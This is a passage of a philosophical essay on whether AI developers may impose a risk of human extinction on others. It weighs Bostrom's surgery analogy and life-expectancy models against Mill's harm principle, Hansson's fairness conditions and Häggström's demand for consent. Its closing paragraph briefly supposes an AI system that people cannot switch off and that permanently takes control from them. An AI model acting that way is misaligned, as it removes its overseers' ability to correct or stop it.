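One solution is to ignore risks below some threshold, but Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that a tradition of rights which forbids stealing even a pin has no principled way to choose one. Another is to permit any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, but this ignores how the risk is distributed. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Venting would cause ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 for sending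 the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and asks when something overrides it. It isn't enough that somebody else gains more than the exposed person stands to lose, because that would let us use one person for another's profit. Requiring each risky act to benefit the person it endangers would be too strict. A stranger's car journey does nothing for me, but I gain from a system in which all of us may drive. People can also trade different risks. I may live near a factory whose products I never use, while someone far away puts up with the fumes from a factory that supplies me.

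Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class lives in safety and comfort. So Hansson's final rule is that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The risk-taker must also give each exposed person a reason why *they* should have to bear the risk, which takes more than showing that the risk is acceptable in the abstract.

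### Whether extinction risk is one more fair exchange

A defender of the developers can use this answer. We already expose one another to risks, such as those from cars and power stations, without asking every stranger first. Advanced AI would add another such risk and might bring enormous benefits. The developers would also share the danger, since they would die with everybody else. On this view, humanity is a single group whose members endanger one another for their common good, so there are no outsiders who could object to the risk.

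Hansson's rule is about when we may impose risks on *other people*, so a gamble that satisfied it would be a justified imposition on others, not a self-regarding risk. That justification would still be enough for most developers, so whether the gamble satisfies the rule deserves a proper test.

The defender's strongest point is that extinction would kill everyone, including the company's directors, whereas a polluting factory mainly endangers its neighbours. But equal danger doesn't make an exchange fair. If I bet your house and mine on a horse and keep most of the winnings, the bet is unfair to you even though we run the same risk.

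Whether everyone gains is partly an empirical question. Counting only length of life, a person with 40 years left and a 10% chance of being killed by AI straight away would break even if survival added about four and a half years. With a 2% chance of death, ten extra months would be enough. Medical advances might add that much, so the developers' case deserves to be taken seriously. But a child with 75 years left would need more than eight extra years to offset the 10% risk. The gamble also has to be compared with the best alternative. If slower development could bring most of the same cures with much less danger, the extra risk would benefit these people very little. Profits and power would go disproportionately to the few who own the systems, which is close to the unfairness in Hansson's society of two classes.

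Reciprocity is even weaker. A driver who endangers me lets me impose the same risk on him, and I can do so by driving. A nurse in Nairobi can't impose anything like an extinction risk on the staff of an AI company, and has no say in how much risk they impose on her. She does expose them to some risks, such as infection if they ever meet, but these are far too small to make the exchange fair. Formally permitting everybody to build such AI systems wouldn't help, because the chance of extinction would grow with every developer who did so, whereas roads remain usable when everybody drives.

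Ordinary exchanges of risk also work because gains and losses even out over many occasions. Hansson explains that if seat-belt laws cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will actually die each year, because there are so many accidents. Hansson adds that a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life can't be evened out in this way, even if every human decision aimed at the best expected result. Extinction can't be evened out either, because someone who loses from one risk in the system can gain from another only while the system lasts.

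An insurer can compensate an injured pedestrian, and a court can award money to a dead pedestrian's family, but after extinction there would be no family, insurer or court. A developer could pay people in advance, perhaps with a share of the company's profits, and a large enough payment might make the risk worthwhile for some of them. Others would refuse at any price, and a payment they never agreed to would not oblige them to accept the risk.

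## Testing the comparison with a patient choosing risky surgery

Some defenders of the gamble compare humanity to a sick person deciding whether to try a dangerous cure, rather than to strangers exchanging risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when the people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive.

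Bostrom describes a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect several more months of life, with a small but growing daily risk of death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks we are all in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health.

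Few people think the law should stop a competent adult from having an operation merely because it is dangerous. If the comparison is sound, it may be the developers' best argument that risking human extinction is the kind of self-regarding conduct that Mill protects.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom offers the comparison with risky surgery as a replacement for one with Russian roulette. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy liken even the safer kinds of advanced AI to a game of roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They believe nobody could control an AI able to improve itself, because nobody could reliably explain or predict its choices. They also see no hurry to build one.

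Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, uses the same image to make a different complaint. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. Two years earlier, he had objected that the companies do this "for private gain", according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

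Bostrom is right that the comparison with Russian roulette leaves out the possible benefit of taking the risk. Someone who survives a round is no healthier than before, whereas a patient who survives the operation may gain years of life. But this doesn't answer Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim about the odds, since almost nobody should choose an operation that is nearly certain to kill them. It also doesn't answer Russell's complaint, which is about who imposes the risk and on whom.

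In the earlier example, Shooter plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate. Suppose the housemate has heart disease, and the five chambers without a bullet hold darts that would cure it. This is a much better gamble for her than the original, and she might well have accepted it if asked. But Shooter still has no right to fire at her while she sleeps.

### What the paper sets aside

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His analysis therefore gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. He also sets aside matters he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

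Bostrom acknowledges these limits. In a note at the top of the version posted on an online forum, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that judging which timing is best all things considered requires weighing other important factors. In the discussion below the post, he declines to defend the person-affecting view as correct and describes it as one possible component of a more plausible view. He adds in the paper's conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

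It would be unfair to treat the paper as proof that companies may launch whatever they like. But a reader on the forum predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison without the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The comparison therefore needs testing regardless of how Bostrom would use it.

### How the model reaches 97%

The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

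Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 more years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 97% risk, the remaining 3% chance of 1,400 years amounts to 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have.

The general condition also allows for the quality of life:

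*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

*m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch. With a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes *m*₀ 1/40, and one of 1,400 years makes *m*₁ 1/1400. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If the weights are equal, the threshold is 97.1%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%.

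This tolerance for risk depends mostly on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proved hard to reverse, the threshold would fall from 97% to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still well above most of the estimates of AI risk quoted earlier, so a supporter of the launch doesn't need to believe in thousand-year lives. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

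A real patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's later models allow for this: safety research reduces the risk over time, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch at once, even at a 95% risk.

These results depend heavily on what people care about. If launching carries a 50% risk that research cannot reduce, the best choice is to launch at once if people value all future years equally, but never to launch if they value each year 3% less than the year before. Even with that discount, launching at once is best if life afterwards would be twice as good. Bostrom also considers people who care less about an extra decade when they already have centuries ahead of them. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept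 a coin flip that would either double our remaining life or end it immediately.

These are differences in patience and appetite for risk, and a real patient knows far more about their own than the surgeon does.

Bostrom's overall advice is more cautious than one would expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because safety researchers could learn most from the finished system. A much longer wait could make sense if another treatment for ageing came first. If we were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, even a 50-year delay might be reasonable, since most of us could expect to live to see the launch.

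### One ward with many patients

The average person with 40 years left is a statistical abstraction. Real patients differ in age, and an operation that improves the average patient's prospects may be terrible for some of them.

If a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with *L* years left would gain life expectancy from a launch with any risk of extinction below 20/(*L* + 20). The same calculation works with Bostrom's 1,400 years.

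| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years | Highest risk worth taking if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% |
| 70 | 22% | 95% |

Suppose the launch carries a 50% risk of extinction and success adds 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 5 years left would have an even chance of living 25 more years. That is 12.5 expected years, a gain of 7.5. Someone with 70 years left would have an even chance of living 90 more, or 45 expected years, and so would lose 25. The two want opposite things, and neither can choose alone because they can't take or avoid the risk separately.

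Some people who work on AI safety do think the risk is that high. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At lower risks the two people may agree. Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10%, but only for the next decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026). At exactly 10%, 20 extra years would be worth the risk for anyone with less than 180 years left to live, and so for everyone. If the gain were small enough, though, the two would disagree even at 10%.

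An average can hide this conflict. Suppose half of humanity has 5 years left and the other half has 75. A launch with a 30% risk of killing everyone immediately, and a 20-year gain for everyone if it succeeds, would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Life expectancy would rise by 12.5 years in the first group but fall by 8.5 in the second. A doctor who operated on a whole ward of such patients to raise their average life expectancy would be reducing it for half of them to increase it for the rest.

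If success really brings 1,400 years, both the person with 5 years left and the person with 70 gain from a launch at a 50% risk, compared with never launching. But they still disagree about when. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

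Suppose again that the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. If we put each person's own risk of death into the formula, the person with 5 years left should want an immediate launch. The person with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, when the risk would be about 11%, but the older person would then have only about a 6% chance of still being alive. The younger person would lose about 330 expected years from an immediate launch, and the older one would lose about 620 from a 14-year delay. The comparison treats humanity as a single patient, but even on assumptions very favorable to superintelligence, no single launch date is best for everyone.

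### What Bostrom says about age and preferences

Bostrom devotes a section to this problem. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. He acknowledges that this puts different groups in conflict.

Bostrom asks what happens if we give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as prioritarianism does. This usually favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick would gain most from one. But the result depends on who counts as worst off. If a full human life is about 70 years and living much longer adds little, young people have the most to lose and the best date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects the idea that living much longer adds little, because years after 70 may seem unattractive today mainly due to the illness and loneliness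 that often come with them.

Weighing people's interests against each other might be useful to a government once it has accepted that a launch affects people with different interests. But a heart patient's choice is very different. Only the patient dies if the operation fails, so the patient doesn't have to decide how much weight to give to other people's lives.

Bostrom also discusses people who care about others. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might prefer an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom suggests that these effects may roughly cancel out. Perhaps they do on average, but we can't infer the grandmother's own preference from an average. In the 20-year example with a 50% risk, she would gain 7.5 expected years, while a grandchild with 70 years left would lose 25. She could refuse the gamble for the child's sake,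 even though it is good for her.

In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from what the model implies is good for them. They may have other beliefs about the risk, care about future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. He thereby separates people's interests from their will, which Mill's principle protects even when they are mistaken.

To show that very old people value their lives, Bostrom cites a study that supports Mill more than Bostrom seems to notice. The study asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up at most one month. The people who would have made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance to trade time away, which is the kind of mistake Mill expected from outsiders who decide for somebody else.

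### Two objections from the forum

Bostrom notes that the extinction risk in the model could equally represent the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader on the forum objected that this has a terrible implication. Suppose one launch has a 97% chance of killing everybody, while another is certain to kill 97% of humanity and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. If we don't know who will survive, each person has the same life expectancy in both cases, so the two are equivalent in the simple model. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children.

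Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that a launch at a 97% risk would increase life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years, which other parts of the paper discuss. Bostrom added that killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two had the same measurable results. A lottery would also leave people with radically unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone started with the same chance.

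Bostrom's explanation of the 97% figure is fair, but the objection doesn't depend on that figure. The same reader pointed out that in Bostrom's timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. We can then compare a 32% chance that everybody dies with the certain death of 32% of humanity. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress might help defend a government that declines to impose a ban, but it is a weaker defence for the developer, who would launch the system.

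Both deals also have a fault that no calculation of life expectancy can reveal. In neither has anyone asked the people who might die.

Another reader complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. Ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand, but a count of healthy years includes none of this. The reader said the surgery comparison reads as if a utilitarian planner decided whether and when to operate.

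Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss concern for one's children, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that it is still useful to work out the trade-offs beforehand. Likewise, we can study the consequences of launching superintelligence without settling who ought to decide. Bostrom thinks the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process anyway.

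This is a good defence of doing the calculation. A surgeon should tell the patient the odds, and Bostrom's model is an attempt to estimate ours. But the reply leaves out the part of the comparison that the developers need. Surgery is the patient's own affair because the patient has the final say, and in a launch by one company almost none of the people at risk would have any say.

### Häggström's demand for consent

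In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a much angrier critique, centred on consent. He objects that Bostrom considers almost nothing except how long and how well existing people will live. This leaves out a preference that some existing people, including Häggström, hold about humanity's future.

Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think you were out of your mind for asking. He has no survey to support this, and some people who are seriously ill might accept a considerable risk. But nobody is entitled to assume that the average person would accept such a risk either, though a reader who has just worked through the tables might easily do so.

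A defender of rapid development could reply that people who don't want the launch are confused and would want it if they understood their true interests. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. The reply relies on hypothetical consent, and whether that can ever replace people's actual answers is a separate question.

An earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), describes a taxi driver who comes to a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger and two members of the passenger's family whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

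The taxi example is unfair to Bostrom because it understates the stakes. Curing every disease is worth more than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side of the gap, jumping it might be reasonable. But the driver should still ask the passengers, and the one having the heart attack can't answer for the other two.

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and he takes the omission as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He is right about the paper's omission, but the charge of elitism goes too far, since Bostrom disclaims any policy conclusion and accepts on the forum that a surgical patient has the final say. Häggström thinks agreement from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a total ban. Even with majority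 agreement, many people would be in the position of patients operated on against their will.

### Operating on people for their own good

Suppose a surgeon correctly believes that an operation would give a patient a longer expected life, but the patient, who is competent and understands the odds, refuses it. A surgeon who operates anyway, because the patient will probably be better off, is clearly being paternalistic. Under Mill's principle, the expected benefit to the patient, however large, doesn't justify operating without the patient's consent.

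Supporters of a ban on advanced AI are usually the ones accused of paternalism, but the surgery comparison can support the same accusation against developers. If a company launches a dangerous system over people's objections and defends the launch by saying that their life expectancy has gone up, the company is exposing them to a risk of death against their will on the grounds that this is good for them.

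Many developers would have other reasons, such as profit or scientific glory. On Gerald Dworkin's definition, the launch would not then be paternalistic, because paternalism depends on why somebody interferes. But it would be no easier to defend, just as a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient for the fee would be no better than one who did it out of kindness. The launch would put other people at risk for the company's own ends, and Mill's principle allows society to prevent that.

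So the developers can't use the benefits to make up for missing consent. If they say they are acting for the good of the people who refuse, they are doing what Mill forbids. They could say instead they are acting for the people who accept, but the launch would still endanger everyone who refuses.

A supporter of the launch might answer that refusing has victims too. If someone with five years left wants the launch and the rest of us prevent it, that person will die of something superintelligence might have cured. Mill holds that people can harm others by failing to act, but he also says society should be much more cautious about compelling people to prevent harm than about stopping them from causing it. A dying patient has a strong claim to an experimental treatment, even a very dangerous one, if it endangers nobody else. It is much harder to believe that the patient should be allowed to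 have it if the surgeon must also operate on everybody in the building.

### What survives of the comparison

The surgery comparison does include the deaths that will happen if nobody builds advanced AI. People who want to stop or delay it sometimes mistakenly write as if the alternative were safe. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end all these deaths immediately, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by up to 0.8 percentage points to save as many existing people as died because of the delay.

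That is a serious harm, though a delay could easily be worth it. If the risk is 10% and a year of research would cut it by a fifth, the delay lowers it by two percentage points. The harm would be much greater if the pause became permanent or moved the work to secret military projects, and Bostrom warns of both. A government that has established its right to intervene still has to consider these harms, and it owes an explanation to the people who will die before the delay ends.

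But extinction differs from ordinary death, even though everyone dies eventually. Bostrom answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by remarking that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies. In the first case we all die together, whereas in the second each of us dies while other people live on, including many whom we love and some who will finish what we started. Many existing people care about that difference, and counting their remaining years leaves it out.

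A heart patient has one body and one life expectancy, and can accept or refuse the operation. For the risk of extinction to be humanity's own choice in the same sense, humanity would have to be like that patient, able to consider the odds and give a single answer.

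## Asking whether humanity can act and agree as one

In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill comes closest to treating a large group like a single patient. He argues that if an individual is free in matters that concern nobody else, then "any number of individuals" must be free to settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns them jointly and nobody else. Mill sets no upper limit on the size of the group, so two hundred people may agree to share a dangerous climb just as two may.

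In one way, humanity as a whole meets Mill's condition more easily than a small group does. If the 500 people of a village agree to live with a crack in their dam, they also endanger the next village downstream, which has not agreed. But if every human being agreed to risk extinction, there would be no human outsiders to object.

This is the best version of the collective reading, but it requires each person's actual agreement. Mill derives the group's liberty from the liberty of its members, and he gives the group no new liberty to act for a member who hasn't agreed. If everyone in a hiking club wants to cross a glacier, they may cross it, but they can't vote to take an unwilling member along. So the passage helps someone who claims that everybody has agreed to the gamble, but not someone who claims that humanity is a single agent with a right to gamble with its own life.

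### The people's power over themselves

Mill opens the book with a history of people who confused those two claims. Under kings, supporters of liberty tried to limit what rulers could do. Once people could elect and dismiss their rulers, some reformers thought such limits were pointless. They believed "the nation did not need to be protected against its own will", because it could hardly tyrannise itself.

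Mill writes that experience of a large democratic republic changed people's minds about the phrases "self-government" and "the power of the people over themselves". He objects to both because they really describe government of each person "by all the rest". In practice, he adds, the will of the people is the will of "the most numerous or the most active part" of them. AI developers are a small part of humanity, but they are certainly the most active part on this subject.

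Anyone can act in humanity's name, even if humanity hasn't chosen the act. The plaque the Apollo 11 astronauts left on the Moon in 1969 reads "We came in peace for all mankind". NASA hadn't asked for humanity's consent, but hardly anyone minded, because only the three volunteers aboard were risking their lives. It would have been outrageous to leave the same plaque if the flight had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth.

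Mill's warning means that anyone who says "humanity has decided" should be able to explain who decided and how. It doesn't rule out a joint choice by everybody, because if everyone really agreed, there would be no "rest" to govern.

### What makes a group an agent

Perhaps humanity could decide as a company does, without every member's agreement. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that a group agent must have aims and beliefs and be able to act on those beliefs to pursue those aims. A group can meet these conditions if it has a procedure for forming aims and beliefs, keeping them reasonably consistent and getting somebody to act on them.

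The consistency is harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose an assembly that represents all of humanity will launch superintelligence only if the benefits would be enormous and the developers can control it. The members fall into three equal camps:

| Camp | Are the benefits enormous? | Can the developers control it? | Should they launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worriers | Yes | No | No |
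| Sceptics | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for launching and a majority rejects the launch. List and Pettit discuss this problem at length and call it the discursive dilemma. The assembly can restore consistency by voting only on the two reasons and letting the conclusion follow. It would then launch, although two-thirds of its members think it shouldn't.

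A group can become a more coherent agent by moving further from what its members want. That may be acceptable in a company, where people who lose the argument can usually sell their shares or find another job, but it is a bad way to obtain consent to a risk of death. Even if humanity had a procedure that made it a coherent agent, "humanity chose this" could be true when most people had opposed the choice.

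A company typically meets List and Pettit's conditions. Its board adopts plans, relies on reports and instructs managers, and it can notice and correct a contradiction between last year's policy and this year's. A state typically meets them too, through its parliament, courts and ministries, though less reliably. Humanity doesn't meet them, because it has no board or parliament and no common set of aims that anybody could consult. Even the eradication of smallpox was the work of many co-operating governments and health workers, not an act of the whole species, since most human beings had no part in planning it. Whether governments could agree to a risk on behalf of their citizens is a separate question about representation.

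Humanity could perhaps become a group agent one day, with a world parliament and an executive to carry out its decisions. Even then, extinction would be very different from the risks that group agents ordinarily take with their own existence. A company that bets everything on one product may go bankrupt, but its staff survive. Czechoslovakia's federal parliament voted to dissolve the country at the end of 1992, and its roughly 15 million inhabitants became citizens of two new countries. In these cases a group agent can risk only itself because its members can survive its end, but humanity's members can't survive its extinction.

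Conscription, in which a state at war compels some of its members to risk death for the sake of the whole, is not a counterexample on Mill's account. He accepts that society may make a person bear "his fair share in the common defence", but he lists this among the things people may have to do *for the benefit of others*. He doesn't defend it by saying that a nation is one self and that its soldiers' lives are therefore its own to risk. A government that imposed the AI gamble on the same grounds would have to show that the gamble was necessary to protect people, and would give up the claim that the risk is self-regarding.

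### Acting together and merely agreeing

People can also act together without any formal organisation, as when two friends carry a piano upstairs. Saunders doubts that consent generally makes an act joint, but he allows that people sometimes act through one another. Suppose a man wants to die, can't bring himself to take his own life, and manipulates someone else into killing him. Depending on the details, we might still call it suicide, because he acted through the other person. But a patient who merely consents to an operation isn't performing it.

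For humanity to risk its own life in this sense, people in general would have to be acting through the developers, by directing the project or at least setting it in motion for this purpose. Most people have never given a developer any instructions. Even if everyone agreed to a launch that a company had planned, their agreement would be closer to the patient's permission than to the man's suicide. That permission would be enough for Mill, but the developers would have to get it first.

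### What "humanity" refers to

Part of the difficulty is that the word "humanity" is ambiguous. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds that people who write about extinction use it in several ways. It can mean all living human beings, or something like a corporate body that stays the same while its members come and go. It can also mean human abilities, such as reasoning, making art and living flourishing lives.

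Finneron-Burns uses imaginary disasters to separate these meanings. In one, a virus destroys everybody's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but people who value human abilities may well say that humanity has ended. In another, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can survive but can't rebuild the population. If "humanity" means all living human beings, it still exists, but Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would find this reassuring. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account humanity ends in both disasters.

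None of these meanings makes the gamble humanity's choice about itself. "All living human beings" refers to eight billion people who can each choose, not to a further chooser. Human abilities can't agree to anything. A corporate body is a more plausible chooser, since we speak of companies and nations as deciding things, but a body that lasts through the generations doesn't belong to its current members. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. If people today gamble with humanity in this sense, they gamble with something they inherited and that others were going to join.

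Some writers define "humanity" so broadly that AI could carry it on. Bostrom has used the word for intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, would include any new kinds of moral agents that we create. A developer might use such a definition to argue that humanity would survive if AI replaced us. Finneron-Burns disagrees, partly because it may matter *to us* that those who go on are beings of our own kind. Under either definition, eight billion people would still be dead.

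Does humanity have a good of its own, beyond the good of its members? Finneron-Burns thinks that the two can conflict. Drastic cuts in carbon emissions might prolong humanity's existence while making the people who live with them worse off. She notes that we could also make people's lives better while shortening humanity's existence. Bostrom's case for an early launch has roughly this form, since existing people may gain many expected years of life from a launch that puts the species' survival at risk.

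Neither view of humanity's good supports the collective reading. If humanity's good is simply the good of its members, a risk to humanity is a risk to each of them, and a developer needs their consent. If humanity has a separate good, anyone who risks people's lives for its sake is sacrificing them to something else. A factory explosion that kills a shareholder still harms that shareholder, even if it benefits the company.

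### Whether extinction would be suicide

People often describe humanity destroying itself as "collective suicide", a phrase that takes the collective reading for granted. The German philosopher Günther Anders, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, objected to the phrase in *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit*, an essay in his 1956 book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*. Christopher John Müller has recently translated the book as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, according to Against the Current (2026).

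Anders admits that he has talked this way himself, with phrases such as "the apocalypse we have made", but he then takes it back. He argues that it would be absurd to say that most human beings had wanted, planned or built the bomb. It would also be dangerous. He says that talk of the "suicide of mankind" gives a magnificent alibi to the people who really do control the bomb's production and use, because if everybody is a potential accomplice, nobody is actually guilty.

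We already make this distinction when a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner. We may call it the pilot's suicide, but we don't say that the passengers killed themselves, because the pilot's death doesn't make theirs any more voluntary.

The comparison with the hydrogen bomb is imperfect because many people use AI and some pay for it, so the public has a larger part in this technology than it had in the bomb. But Anders's point was about who controls the dangerous technology, and buying a chatbot subscription is very different from deciding to launch superintelligence.

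Anders thinks people who understand the danger become guilty if they fail to warn those who don't, even though they would be victims themselves. In *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), a Spanish edition of his theses on the atomic age, the editors explain that he distinguishes responsibility for making the apocalypse from responsibility for not stopping its makers. People can therefore be to blame for failing to stop a gamble they took no part in.

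He also saw that the makers can be hard to identify. If the bomb were used, the work would have been split into so many small steps across so many offices that nobody involved would seem to have used it. "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean", as he puts it. The same could be true of an engineer who improves one part of a training run. On List and Pettit's theory, a company can be responsible for what it does even when no single employee seems to be. But the responsible group agent would then be the company, or the state that backed it, and not humanity.

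One objection to leaving the choice to the people who know most comes from Anders, who in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) calls it folly to think that some people could be more competent than others where the end of the world is at stake. This goes too far if it means that an AI researcher knows no more than a baker about how a system might fail. It is much more plausible about the decision to accept the risk, because expertise in building a machine doesn't give anyone special insight into whether the baker's life is worth staking on it.

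### If every adult agreed

Suppose, though, that every competent adult on Earth heard the arguments, understood the uncertainty and freely agreed to the risk. This won't happen, but the developers' claim would be strongest in this case, and even then it would not meet Mill's conditions.

Children are the most obvious gap in humanity's consent. Mill holds that they can't give the kind of consent that would protect an act from interference, and more than two billion people, over a quarter of humanity, are under 18. Some adults can't consent either, such as those with advanced dementia.

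Parents often consent for their children, as when a sick child needs an operation. But their consent is valid only because they are supposed to be acting for the child's good, and a court can overrule them if they plainly aren't. Mill was scathing about any father who treated his child as if it were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". If a child isn't part of its parents, a risk they accept for it is a risk to somebody else.

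A defender of the gamble can fairly reply that adults have to decide for children either way. If they reject superintelligence, some children may die of diseases that it would have cured. This is true, and the gamble may even be good for most children. But then adults are weighing what is good for other people, so the choice falls outside the self-regarding part of Mill's sphere.

Waiting until today's children grow up would not help either, because more would have been born by then. Everyone alive could be an adult only if no one had been born for 18 years.

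People also change their minds. Mill says that joint agreements raise no difficulty "so long as the will of all the persons implicated remains unaltered". If about 5.5 billion adults agreed and only one in a million had second thoughts each year, 5,500 people would waver annually, or 15 a day, so unanimity would last about an hour and a half. More than 100 million people also turn 18 every year, and someone would have to ask each of them whether they agree.

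Mill thinks that people should generally keep their engagements to one another, and a developer that had spent billions in reliance on humanity's consent would have a real grievance if people withdrew it. But he also suggests that almost no agreement should be completely irrevocable unless it concerns money or something with a monetary value. On this view, a person who withdrew might owe the developer some compensation, but it would be grotesque to say that they had to let it risk killing them.

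### Whether the slavery argument carries over

Those who agree to risk extinction also agree to risk losing every choice they might have made afterwards, which raises Mill's argument against slavery contracts again. An obvious objection to applying it here is that a slave's loss of liberty is certain, while extinction is only possible.

But adding chance wouldn't make slavery acceptable. Suppose a contract gave you a fortune, but you then had to roll a ten-sided die and become the other party's slave for life if it came up one. If Mill's argument applied only when the loss of freedom was certain, courts would have to enforce this contract, and anyone who wanted a slave could avoid the rule by including a die roll. Surely a court should refuse to hand over the loser, just as it would refuse to hand over someone who had sold himself outright.

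The unsafe bridge remains a difficulty, since Mill lets the walker go on. The two cases probably differ in what society would have to do. To enforce a slavery contract, it would have to use force against a living person who now wants to be free, on the grounds that he once agreed to be a slave. Nobody has to force the walker to do anything. The walker can turn back at any point before falling, and after a fatal fall can no longer have a change of mind for anyone to override.

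Extinction resembles the bridge because a fatal launch would leave nobody whose changed mind the developers could ignore. The resemblance to slavery comes before the launch, when people could still change their minds. If a company went ahead after someone had withdrawn, it would be holding that person to an earlier yes by force, as a slave-owner does. So the slavery argument rules out treating anyone's agreement as binding before the launch, but not a gamble that everyone still wants at that moment. Unlike a slave, whom a court can release years after the sale, people could not be released from this agreement once a lethal system was running.

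The argument applies more fully to a different AI disaster, in which people survive but permanently lose control to a system they can't switch off. They would still want things but have no power to get them, which is much closer to what Mill feared in slavery. Their children would also be born into a condition they never chose.

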